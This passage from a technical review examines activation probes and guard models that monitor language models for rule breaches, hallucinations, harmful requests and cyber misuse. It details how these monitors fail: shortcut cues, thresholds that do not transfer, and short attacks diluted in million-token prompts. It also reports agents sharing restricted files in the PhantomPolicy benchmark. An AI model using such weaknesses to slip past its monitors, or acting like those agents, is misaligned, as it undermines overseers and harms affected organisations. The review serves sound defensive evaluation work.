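The probes may also have failed because the format changed. The calibration examples were mostly a single question and answer, while over 90% of the test conversations had several turns. In one calibration pair, the compliant answer politely declines to name the maximum discount, and the non-compliant one bluntly offers 20%. A probe trained on such pairs can learn to recognise bluntness, which is little help in a long conversation where the breach was a polite refusal several turns earlier. Whitening is less vulnerable to this problem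 because it doesn't learn its directions from the contrast between the two answers.

The format did not seem to harm whitening itself. Its F1 was 0.91 on conversations of six or more turns and 0.85 on those of three or fewer, although the share of breaches may differ between the two groups. These scores make it less likely that the change of format makes the activations unusable, but a linear probe could still have learned the wrong feature from them.

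The experiment can't separate the two explanations. One useful test would be to give the linear probes more labels, since going from 100 to 750 examples per category raised the F1 of whitening on Llama-3.1-8B from 75.6% to 79.1%. Another would be to train a probe on the same 15 directions that whitening uses, because using so few directions might by itself prevent much of the overfitting. The probes' AUC would also help, because a low F1 may mean that a probe ranks conversations badly, or only that the threshold chosen on short examples is wrong for long ones.

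### A threshold that did not transfer

Rachmil and colleagues also tested whitening on real agent records from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to serve airline customers. They found 25 records in which the agent broke the airline's policy and paired them with 25 compliant ones. Whitening separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.87. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.77 to 0.97, because there were so few records.

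At the threshold chosen on the calibration examples, F1 was 0.67, the same as from flagging all 50 records, and GPT-4o-mini did better. The researchers then reset only the threshold, using a few labelled records. F1 rose to 0.79 with two records and 0.86 with 14. These gains may be overstated because some records may have been used both to set the threshold and to test it. The largest calibration set had 50 records, as many as the whole test.

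An organisation that adopts this method should therefore expect to label some real cases, including breaches, whenever the format of its traffic changes. Fourteen cases may be enough for a balanced threshold, but not for a strict one. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 compliant cases, by the calculation described earlier. Rachmil and colleagues leave such low rates to future work.

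### Changing a rule without retraining

When a rule changes, whitening needs new examples and about three minutes of computation per category. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, try to avoid even that. They train one classifier on activations to recognise 23 concepts, such as making a threat, discussing taxation or telling the user to click on something. A rule combines these concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their rule for phishing messages is:

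create content AND (click or enter OR provide something OR personal information)

The classifier, a small recurrent network, scores five tokens at a time. In the main tests, a rule is met once all the required concepts have appeared in the conversation, even if far apart. Editing a rule requires no new training if the classifier already covers its concepts. Adding a new concept requires about 300 short example texts and retraining the classifier with them.

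The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, comparing them with acceptable conversations on closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations and the share of acceptable conversations classified correctly, was 0.96 for the rules and 0.92 for a classifier trained directly on the kinds of misuse. The rules had an average false-positive rate below 1%, compared with 7% for the direct classifier. GPT-4.1 wrote both the concept examples and the test conversations, which may have made the task easier.

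The false-positive rate on ordinary conversations was less consistent, at 0.8% for one collection and 8.8% for another. The higher rate would be unacceptable in most products. It may be due to unrelated concepts in different parts of a long conversation, which can together satisfy a rule's conditions. Many business rules are also hard to write in this form because the concepts are either present or absent, so they can't express a discount limit of 15% or a 60-day deadline for returns.

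A third option is to include the rules in the text that the model processes, as DynaGuard does. The operator can then change a rule by editing the text, but the detector's verdict may not depend on the rules given there. Li, Zhao and Xiao tested this by deleting only the rule that a conversation broke, which makes the conversation compliant. The verdict changed to compliant in 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, compared with 64% for the general model Qwen3-4B and 82% for a version that reasons before answering. Qwen3-4B rarely flagged anything even with the full policy, so its rate may be inflated if it includes conversations already classified as compliant before the deletion.

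On another benchmark, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2% when the researchers reordered the rules, which should make no difference either. They trained their own guard, LPG-4B, on varied rule lists to reduce such errors. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG-4B's accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B, which has twice as many parameters.

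A probe on a model that processes the rules could have the same weakness, since it can score well by recognising text that usually breaks rules. Rachmil and colleagues report no test in which they deleted rules. Such a test would be easy to add because the benchmark already records which rule each conversation breaks.

### What a legal label needs

Whether an output is lawful depends on more than a written rule. Hoover and colleagues mention the case in which Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered. Such an offer contains nothing that a guard model would flag as harmful. Its legal effect depended on the airline's actual terms and on what the customer did after receiving the offer.

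Consider a chatbot that tells a caller that a named patient's test came back positive. HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, restricts the disclosure of health information. To label the answer lawful or unlawful, an annotator would need at least five things:

| Element | What the annotator needs to know in this case |
|---|---|
| Text | Whether the answer identifies the patient and reveals the result |
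| Facts | Who runs the chatbot, and whether the caller is the patient, her doctor or her employer |
| Jurisdiction | Whether HIPAA applies, or another law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| Date | Which version of the law was in force on that day |
| Exceptions | Whether the law permits the disclosure, for example for treatment |

Telling a caller about a patient can be lawful if the caller is her doctor and unlawful if the caller is her employer, even when the wording is the same. A probe is certain to have access only to the text, so if the conversation doesn't establish who is calling, the correct label depends on a fact the probe may not have.

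Companies usually turn the law into an instruction, such as a ban on revealing test results before the caller has proved their identity, so that the detector only has to check whether an answer follows the instruction. But an answer that breaks the instruction may be lawful, for instance if the unverified caller really was the patient. Following the instruction may also be unlawful if the law has changed or the instruction omits a requirement.

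DynaBench's legal categories contain instructions of this kind. Among the rules that Hoover and colleagues classify as regulatory compliance, one requires the chatbot to give the specifications of a technical standard for cabling, and another requires it to get the user's consent before changing a database. The labels record whether the chatbot followed the written policy, not whether its output was lawful.

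### Regulations and HIPAA

Rachmil and colleagues report separate results for rules on regulations and rules on HIPAA:

| Category | False-positive rate | Share of breaches missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| HIPAA | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

The F1 scores are close, although the detector wrongly flagged compliant HIPAA conversations almost three times as often. The explanation is the high share of breaches in the HIPAA test. If π is that share, correct flags make up 0.97π of all conversations, missed breaches 0.03π and false alarms 0.41(1 − π). F1 is twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the missed breaches and the false alarms:

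0.89 = 1.94π / (1.94π + 0.03π + 0.41(1 − π))

Solving for π gives 0.66, so about two thirds of the HIPAA conversations are breaches. Because only about a third are compliant, even a high false-positive rate adds few false alarms. Flagging every HIPAA conversation would give an F1 of 0.80. The same calculation for regulations gives a breach share of about 55%.

Precision would be much lower in real use, where violations are rarer than in the tests. If 1% of exchanges broke a rule, the reported error rates would give a precision of 2.3% for HIPAA and 6.5% for regulations, which is too low to block answers automatically.

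The HIPAA figure is also uncertain because the category is small. For example, missing one of 33 breaches and flagging seven of 17 compliant conversations would produce exactly the reported values. If those were the counts, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The error rates for the rarest categories, such as transactions (false-positive rate 0.83), are consistent with samples of about ten conversations.

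The high false-positive rate in the transactions category may come from a threshold that was set too low. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer separated breaches from compliant conversations in that category with an AUC of 0.98, though the false-positive rate was apparently measured on Qwen2.5-7B. A low threshold could also explain the false alarms on HIPAA, but the published error rates don't show how many breaches a higher one would miss.

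### Copied text and personal data

Copyright seems a promising legal target for probes, because a model may process text differently when it reproduces a protected book from memory than when it composes a new sentence. *Representation Engineering* (2023) explored this difference, with reference to confidential and copyrighted content, by comparing activations on famous quotations with those on quotations that GPT-4 had invented.

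Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained probes for memorised text on Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. He collected 100 passages that the model could continue with high confidence and matched each with a similar passage it had not memorised. For example, he paired a famous speech with an unfamiliar one of the same style and length. He found that a single activation in the model's feed-forward layers distinguished memorised tokens from others with 99% accuracy.

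He then used a single such value to label two million tokens from a large text collection and trained linear and two-layer probes on them. The probes were 99.9% accurate, but this figure measures how well they reproduce the labels from that value, and the memorised tokens and the others also came from different kinds of text. A test on the matched passages provides better evidence, and the two-layer probe's accuracy there remained close to 100%.

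Memorised text is not always unlawfully copied, however. Slonski's passages include the Gettysburg Address, the Bible and software licences, many of which anyone may reproduce. Besides memorisation, a copyright label would have to take into account whether the work is still protected, who gave permission, how much the model copied and whether an exception such as quotation applies.

A memorisation probe can also miss copying. When Slonski rewrote a memorised speech with synonyms and placed five other rewritten versions before it, the probe's score at one layer fell from 99.8 to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. A close paraphrase can still infringe copyright. With five exact copies before the speech, the score was 37.6, because the model could repeat the text from its context instead of recalling it. The probe could therefore miss the copying when a user pastes in a protected article and asks for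 it back.

Memorisation probes may be more useful for prevention. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that uses one direction in the activations to detect recall of training text and another to change the activations. A calibrated gate controls when the method intervenes. The method mainly targets word-for-word reproduction, so an operator could use it to reduce copying without deciding whether each passage is protected by copyright.

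The closest results for personal data come from detectors built for other purposes. Rozenfeld and colleagues' classifier includes personal information as a concept, but it covers the topic in general, including a harmless explanation of why passwords should be secret. Whitening had an F1 of 0.99 on DynaBench's information-leakage category, but this again measures compliance with a company's instructions. A detector of unlawful disclosure would also have to distinguish repeating a customer's address to her from giving it to a stranger.

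None of these detectors was trained on lawyers' labels or on labels that identify a statutory provision, so their results do not show how well a probe would agree with a lawyer's judgement.

### When the deciding fact is missing

A detector can fail even when the rule is clear and the labels are good. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to send a folder of onboarding files to a new engineer. The human resources department has restricted one of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", to its own staff and management, but nothing the agent receives, including the file name, mentions the restriction. The agent shares all three files and breaks the company's policy.

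Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a benchmark of such cases with 60 violations and 60 similar but permitted actions. The cases include messages to people who have left the company and summaries for outside partners that draw on an internal report. The files and contact details contain ordinary business data but no labels for confidentiality or status. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed between 54 and 59 of the 60 violations when instructed to complete requests quickly.

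No probe can detect a fact that has no effect on the model's input. Two companies could have identical files, including a reference sheet that only one of them has restricted. If an employee at each company makes the same request, the agent receives the same context. The model computes its activations from that context and its fixed weights, so the activations are also the same, and any probe gives both cases the same score. Random sampling can make the two answers differ, but the difference doesn't depend on the restriction.

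A probe must therefore flag both cases or neither. Over many such pairs, its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate at every threshold, so its AUC is 0.5. More labels, a different layer or a larger probe would not change this. At best, the probe could learn how often files of this kind are restricted, which might justify a warning about all of them.

Many of the benchmark's cases contain clues, so a probe might score above chance on the whole set. The violations and permitted actions involve different files or recipients, and some files mention pay or prices. A simple filter that searched the visible text for such words and for amounts of money found 40% of the violations, and 96% of its flags were correct. When Wu and Gong added general company rules to the instructions, without saying which files or people they applied to, the share of violations that the models committed fell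 from 95.3% to 40.7%. The models could evidently infer some restrictions from the content, and a probe might do the same.

For the other cases, the missing fact has to come from the company's records. Wu and Gong's checking system, Sentinel, looks up the recipient and the files before an action takes effect. It simulates the action on a copy of the records and tests the result against seven conditions, such as that a file reserved for human resources goes only to authorised staff. Sentinel blocked 267 of 304 violations and wrongly flagged five permitted actions. These results depend on complete records. Wu and Gong wrote the records for the benchmark, and a real company's records are likely to have gaps.

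An operator could also add the restriction to the information that the agent receives with each file. A probe might then detect the restriction in the agent's activations, but the agent might also act on the restriction and leave the file out.

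## Tests of what the probe has learned

Even when the activations contain the deciding fact, a probe may rely on a cue that merely accompanies the target. Researchers can test for this by varying the cue and the target separately. A probe that relies on the cue raises false alarms when the cue is kept but the target is removed, and misses real cases when the target is kept but the cue is changed.

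### Task type as a substitute for error

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the type of task is a misleading cue in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with human labels for hallucination. Each prompt supplies source material and asks the model to use it to answer a question, summarise a text or turn structured data into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated far more often on the last task than on the other two.

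The researchers built a classifier that ignores the answer. It calls every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct. Its AUC was 0.712, slightly above the 0.704 of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. The leading detector on this dataset, ReDeEP, reached 0.732 or 0.746, depending on the version. ReDeEP combines a measure of the model's attention to the supplied material with a measure of how strongly the feed-forward parts of its layers change the activations. The AUCs look different when each task has its own row:

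| Task | Share of hallucinations | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Data to text | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The AUC for all tasks combined can be higher than the AUC for any single task, because many of the pairs it compares match a hallucination from one task with a correct answer from another. A probe can rank many of these pairs correctly just by recognising the task, which is easy to do from the activations. A linear probe on the last token identified the data-to-text prompts, which contain JSON data, with an AUC of 1.0.

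ReDeEP learns no weights from labels, but users must tune its settings on a dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues swapped the settings tuned on RAGTruth with those tuned on Dolly, another collection of answers based on supplied text. On Llama-3-8B, the AUC on RAGTruth fell from 0.754 to 0.723. On Dolly it fell from 0.622 to 0.500, which is chance.

The researchers then tested detectors from RAGTruth on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.52, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier 0.55 and the linear probe 0.51. The linear probe's figure may understate how well it ranks answers. On two of the RAGTruth tasks, its AUC equals its recall to four decimal places, which happens when researchers compute the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts and average the recall over both classes. If they did so here, 0.51 means that the probe's threshold failed on SQuAD, but its scores might still carry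 some information. The other two detectors' results don't follow this pattern, so their ranking seems to have failed.

Dubanowska and colleagues also cite earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, in which negating the test sentences reduced Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to chance performance. Li and colleagues similarly concluded from the wider comparison in OpenHalDet that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but doesn't guarantee robust gains.

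### One direction in paired answers

Pairing each question with both correct and hallucinated answers removes the task shortcut, since the task no longer predicts the label. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used data of this kind to study the geometry of the error signal. They took 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from HaluEval-Dialogue and 5,848 from FaithDial, and ran them through three models of seven to eight billion parameters. If μ₁ is the mean activation of hallucinated answers at the last token and μ₀ that of correct ones, the mean-shift direction is

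δ = μ₁ − μ₀

and the simplest possible score is δ · h, the position of an activation h along that direction. The average AUCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset were:

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions | 0.928 |
| All directions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
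| All directions except δ | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the fall to 0.499 that the mean shift is necessary for detection. However, with a logistic regression, the same fall would occur for any target that a linear probe can detect. When all weights are zero, the gradient of the loss is proportional to μ₀ − μ₁. Removing δ makes the two means equal, so the gradient is zero, and because the loss is convex, no other weights can lower it.

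The 0.834 is more informative. The single direction accounts for about three quarters of the penalised probe's advantage over chance, although it contains less than 3% of the variance in the activations. The other directions add to this by cancelling noise. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, plus a random disturbance, and a second number contains only the same disturbance. The second number is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first removes the disturbance and leaves exactly 1 or 0. Lee and colleagues found support for this explanation. A linear method that accounts for how the dimensions vary together reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

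More complicated probes didn't help. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations, and none of 12 alternative designs did better. Answer length alone had an AUC of at most 0.61, so it wasn't the cue the probes relied on.

But the direction depends on the data. Mean-shift directions from different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues took the direction from TruthfulQA's prepared answers and applied it to activations from the model's own generated text. The AUC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe trained and tested on the prepared answers. The pilot covers 817 examples and transfers only the direction, not the full probe. Even so, it suggests that high scores on prepared answers may not carry over to generated ones, which a deployed error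 detector has to work on. Obeso and colleagues saw much smaller losses when a probe scored another model's answers, but they had trained it on answers written by language models.

### Requests that only sound harmful

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding tests for harm in *False Sense of Security*, using requests without generated answers. They combined harmful requests from collections such as AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench with ordinary ones from Alpaca, Dolly and two question-answering datasets. For each pair of collections, they trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on the last token's activation in the last layer.

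To test the probes on new data, the researchers used Alpaca for the acceptable training requests and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions for the harmful ones. The accuracies cover seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters:

| Test data | Trained on BeaverTailsEval | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out requests from the training collections | 99% to 100% | 99% |
| Dolly (all acceptable) | 79% to 88% | 89% to 95% |
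| HarmBench (all harmful) | 11% to 31% | 0% to 8% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 12% to 43% | 0% to 15% |

Each new test set contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench is the true-positive rate, and accuracy on Dolly is 100% minus the false-positive rate. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to fully explain the results. It could lower one of these accuracies without affecting how the probe ranks requests, but in six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the acceptable requests in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench.

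A likely reason is the form of the training data. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and Alpaca contains instructions, so a probe can tell the two apart by form without detecting harm. AdvBench also contains instructions, so such a probe would classify them as acceptable.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of wording more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of these. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the acceptable requests in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent contexts.

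In another comparison, a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data. This shows that wording is enough to separate the collections, but not that the probes use the same words. The rewritten requests are better evidence of what the probes learned, but they don't show that the activations lack a representation of harm. The training data contained no harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, so nothing in training discouraged the probes from relying on style.

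### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found an even simpler cue. In that study's data, every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, but almost no Alpaca prompt did. Checking for end punctuation separated the two collections with an AUC above 0.99. Punctuation may therefore have contributed to the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' probes, which was at least 99% on the same two collections.

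After removing the end punctuation, Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. The 12 models were small, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. One method uses the difference between the class means, as Lee and colleagues did for errors. A second adjusts the direction to maximise a smooth version of the AUC:

average over all pairs of sigmoid(w · (xᵢ − xⱼ))

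where xᵢ is the activation vector of a harmful prompt and xⱼ that of an acceptable one. A third method scores each prompt by the angle between its activation vector and a reference direction.

The test set had 670 harmful prompts, including some from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 750 acceptable ones, a third of them from XSTest. The first three rows of the table are averages over the 12 models. Latent Guard is a probe from Zhao and colleagues, and the other three are guard models:

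| Detector | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUC | 0.982 | 80% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 71% |
| Angle method | 0.962 | 61% |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 58% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30% |

All three ways of fitting a direction have an average AUC above 0.96, but at the strict threshold the best detects 80% of harmful prompts and the worst 61%. ShieldGemma, a publicly available guard model from Google, detects about 30% despite an AUC of 0.94. It performed worst on XSTest, so its true-positive rate would probably be higher if all the acceptable prompts were ordinary.

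These true-positive rates are much less certain than the AUCs. At a 1% false-positive rate, only seven or eight of the 750 acceptable prompts lie above the threshold, so a few unusual prompts can shift it. For one version of Qwen2.5, the difference of means detected 53% of harmful prompts, with a 95% interval from 33% to 62%.

Llorente-Saguer's results on new data are far better than those of Wang and colleagues. Directions from AdvBench and Alpaca separated HarmBench from XSTest with an average AUC of 0.979. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because an AUC doesn't require a threshold to transfer. The training data also differ. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist of instructions, so the difference between questions and instructions couldn't serve as a shortcut. Llorente-Saguer also chose the best layer on validation data and took the maximum of each dimension over all tokens, whereas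 Wang and colleagues' main tests used the last token in the last layer. A probe trained on a narrow dataset therefore doesn't always fail on new harm data.

### Whether harm has one direction

A single direction detects harm well, but which direction is found depends on how it is extracted, which is a reason to doubt that it is the model's representation of harm. Llorente-Saguer extracted the direction in two ways from the same layer and the same chat-formatted prompts. One method takes the maximum of each dimension over the tokens of the request, and the other uses only the last token of the whole input. The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average over four models.

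The two harm directions are 73 degrees apart. Identical directions would be 0 degrees apart, while unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Random directions were on average 88 degrees from the harm direction. The two harm directions are therefore more similar than chance would produce, but far from the same. The cosine of 73 degrees is about 0.29, so a movement of ten units along one direction is a movement of only 2.9 units along the other.

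Two directions can both detect harm even if they are 73 degrees apart. Suppose that harmful and acceptable prompts lie ten units apart along one direction and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along a second direction 73 degrees away, the groups are still 2.9 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.98 if the scores are normally distributed. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, which compared directions from two ways of extracting activations, each direction had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on activations extracted the other way.

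Removing the last-token direction from the activations lowered the AUC of last-token probes by 0.19 to 0.40, but changed the AUC of probes that take the maximum over tokens by at most 0.02. Some loss was inevitable for the last-token probes, for the same reason as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Harm detection therefore did not depend on a single direction shared by both methods.

The last-token direction may partly represent refusal. It is constructed in the same way as the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues (2024) used to control whether a model refuses a request. This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately, at different token positions. It also fits a test on models from which developers had removed the refusal direction, where the AUC of the maximum-based probes stayed within 0.003 of the original. Llorente-Saguer leaves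 open whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or two.

The direction can also change when developers fine-tune the model. In three model families, the harm directions of the base and instruction-tuned models were 17 to 39 degrees apart, and the base model's direction lost at most 0.010 AUC on the tuned model. In Gemma-3, tuning rotated the direction by 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUC of 0.922 on the tuned model, but at a 1% false-positive rate it found only 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 75% for a new direction. An operator who checked only the AUC after a model update could miss this failure.

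### Technical terms in expert text

Technical terms can also mislead probes that score an exchange while the model is still writing. As described earlier, He and colleagues try to reduce the resulting false alarms by averaging the eight highest-scoring windows of text and adding a training penalty on uneven scores. With z̄ₜ as the average score of the window ending at token t, before the sigmoid, the penalty is a weighted variance:

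penalty = Σₜ pₜ · (z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σₜ pₜ, where pₜ = sigmoid(z̄ₜ / 2)

Here μ is the average of the window scores, weighted by the same pₜ, so high-scoring windows count most. He and colleagues apply the penalty only to harmless exchanges. In harmful ones, the evidence may be concentrated in a few places, and penalising that made detection slightly worse.

Their main measure is a variant of AUC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The comparison is with an earlier training rule from Cunningham and colleagues, which gives high-scoring windows more weight. On biological test sets with Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

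| Training rule | Low-false-positive AUC |
|---|---|
| Earlier rule | 65.4% |
| Earlier rule with the penalty | 69.0% |
| Average of eight windows | 78.8% |
| Average of eight windows with the penalty | 82.2% |

Most of the gain came from averaging the windows. Ordinary AUC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, while the true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose by 35.6%. He and colleagues call the 35.6% a relative gain, but it is probably in percentage points, since they also report the increase from 65.35% to 82.15% as 16.80%.

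The remedy helped less in chemistry, where the score on the same model rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. The choice of activations mattered more, with probes on the output of the feed-forward parts scoring 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes on the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

The biological average also includes two test sets with very different scores. The new probe scored 96.0% at separating attacks from ordinary conversations, but 68.3% on a set in which both the violations and the acceptable exchanges are about biology, so vocabulary is much less useful for telling them apart.

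He and colleagues also wrote 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous biological agents in contexts such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and translations. Every probe had a lower AUC on these prompts than on the regular tests. The new rule scored 1.5 and 2.7 points higher than the earlier one on two of the models, which only partly solved the problem. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier had a similar drop in AUC, which suggests that keyword shortcuts aren't specific to probes. Most probes also flagged requests for advice on Plague Inc., a video game in which the player spreads a disease.

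### Different cues, different controls

Many of the cues for error come from how researchers assemble datasets. In RAGTruth, the type of task predicts the label, and Lee and colleagues' data uses answers prepared in advance. Some cues for harm are also artefacts of collection, such as the full stops in AdvBench, but others exist in real traffic. Names of pathogens, for example, are probably more common in harmful requests than in ordinary conversation. A probe that uses them can work well for most users' requests and still fail on those from biologists.

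The controls have to match the cues:

| | Error probe | Harm probe |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cues | Task type, prompt format, negation, prepared answers | Questions against instructions, punctuation, alarming words, technical terms |
| Baseline without activations | Predict the label from the task or the answer's length | Predict the label from word counts or punctuation |
| Keep the cue, remove the target | Correct answers from a task with many errors | Harmless requests in harmful phrasing, and expert discussions |
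| Keep the target, change the cue | Errors in generated answers from a new dataset | Harmful requests from new sources and in other phrasing |
| Measure | AUC within each task | True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, with hard negatives |

For breaches of an organisation's rules, the closest equivalent is the rule-deletion test that Li, Zhao and Xiao ran on guard models.

### What broader training data can repair

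Developers can reply that these failures come from narrow training data, and that more sources and hard negatives would correct them. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one ordinary collection, so their results don't contradict this. Adding the harmless rewrites to the training data would penalise a probe for relying on phrasing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also supports the reply, since a probe trained on several kinds of truth and lying did well on all of them.

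Results from He and colleagues limit how much to expect from hard negatives, which are harmless texts about sensitive subjects. They note that Cunningham and colleagues had already trained on a substantial amount of such text and still had false alarms. In their own comparison, He and colleagues improved detection without additional data by changing how the probe combines scores. Hard negatives may still have prevented many other false alarms, and a comparison with a probe trained without them would show whether they did.

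Training a probe on more sources can add a shortcut. RAGTruth covers three tasks whose error rates differ so much that a probe trained on all of them can learn to recognise the task rather than the errors. None of the detectors trained on RAGTruth transferred to SQuAD. Broader data helps more if each source contains a similar share of errors.

Geometry also limits how well a linear probe transfers to new datasets. If the error directions of several datasets are almost perpendicular, one probe can still combine them by adding them. With four perpendicular directions of equal strength, the combined direction preserves half of the distance between the classes in each dataset, but none of it in a fifth dataset whose direction is perpendicular to all four. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the probe with a modest number of labels from the new domain. In their tests, a probe restricted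 to a few directions worked better with up to 200 labels, and the full logistic regression worked better with 500 or more.

Some changes in the data do not require new labels. He and colleagues trained one probe only on English exchanges and another on the same number of exchanges in many languages. On non-English text, the English-only probe had an AUC of 99.66% and the multilingual probe 99.74%. The language model evidently represents the relevant content similarly across languages, although these tests compared attacks with ordinary conversations, which are easy to tell apart. Changes in format can be harder to handle. Whitening needed a new threshold on agent records, and problems with very long inputs influenced the design of Google's probes.

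## Google's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes classify users' inputs. Kramár and colleagues left the model's outputs to future work and didn't test whether a probe could interrupt an answer partway through. An input probe can prevent harmful output by stopping a harmful request, but it can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looks acceptable. The study informed probes that Google deployed in Gemini, and its tests included inputs of about a million tokens.

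### Attacks and legitimate security work

A security engineer testing her own company's login page asks many of the same questions as someone trying to break into it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series on managing the risks of advanced AI, describes how the capabilities that help defenders find and patch vulnerabilities can also help attackers exploit them. Attack requests also resemble ordinary coding requests, which are far more common than requests about attack or defense.

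A detector can therefore raise two kinds of false alarm, one on ordinary use and one on legitimate security work. To measure the second kind, security experts collected and labelled hard negatives. These include questions about past incidents, requests to review code for vulnerabilities, and questions from learners on educational security platforms. A second set consists of synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious. They resemble the conversations in another synthetic set, in which the user starts with harmless questions and works towards an attack over several turns.

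The training set is small, with 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over a conversation. The paper's overview of its datasets indicates that training also included hard negatives, but this breakdown does not list them, so it is unclear how much of the probes' ability to recognise legitimate security work came from labelled examples of it.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. They took the ordinary training prompts from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts from another. They also set each probe's threshold on prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the probe on coding prompts, where false alarms are more likely.

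### What each mistake costs

To compare detectors on a single scale, Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of error a weight:

| Error | Weight | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging ordinary use | 50 | Short coding prompts, very long coding prompts |
| Flagging legitimate security work | 2 | Short requests, conversations |
| Missing an attack | 5 | Short requests, conversations, very long prompts, two sets of adversarial prompts |

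The published totals match this calculation:

weighted error = (50 · F + 2 · H + 5 · M) / 57

where F, H and M are the average error rates over the test sets in the three rows. (The paper's own formula applies the weights to each test set separately, which would give different totals.) For Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, F is 0.5%, H is 16.9% and M is 11.5%. The weighted error is therefore (25 + 33.8 + 57.5) / 57, or 2.04%.

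The weights reflect a judgement about which users should bear the false alarms. Flagging 4% of ordinary prompts adds as much to the weighted error as flagging every legitimate security request. Kramár and colleagues explain that a monitor should almost never flag ordinary use, while occasional flags on security work are acceptable. That may be reasonable for a general assistant, but a company that sells a coding tool to security teams would need to give much more weight to false alarms on legitimate security requests.

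According to the dataset overview, the data for setting thresholds contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. If so, the weight of 2 affected the probes' test scores but not their thresholds. The thresholds also didn't account for long inputs, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### A short attack in a million tokens

Gemini accepts inputs long enough to hold several code repositories. To test probes on such inputs, Kramár and colleagues combined short harmful and harmless requests with related public code until each prompt was close to the maximum length. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

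A probe that averages its token scores can't detect a short attack within a very long prompt. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 50-token attack, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a positive average. The attack's tokens would have to score about 18,000 each to bring the average above zero.

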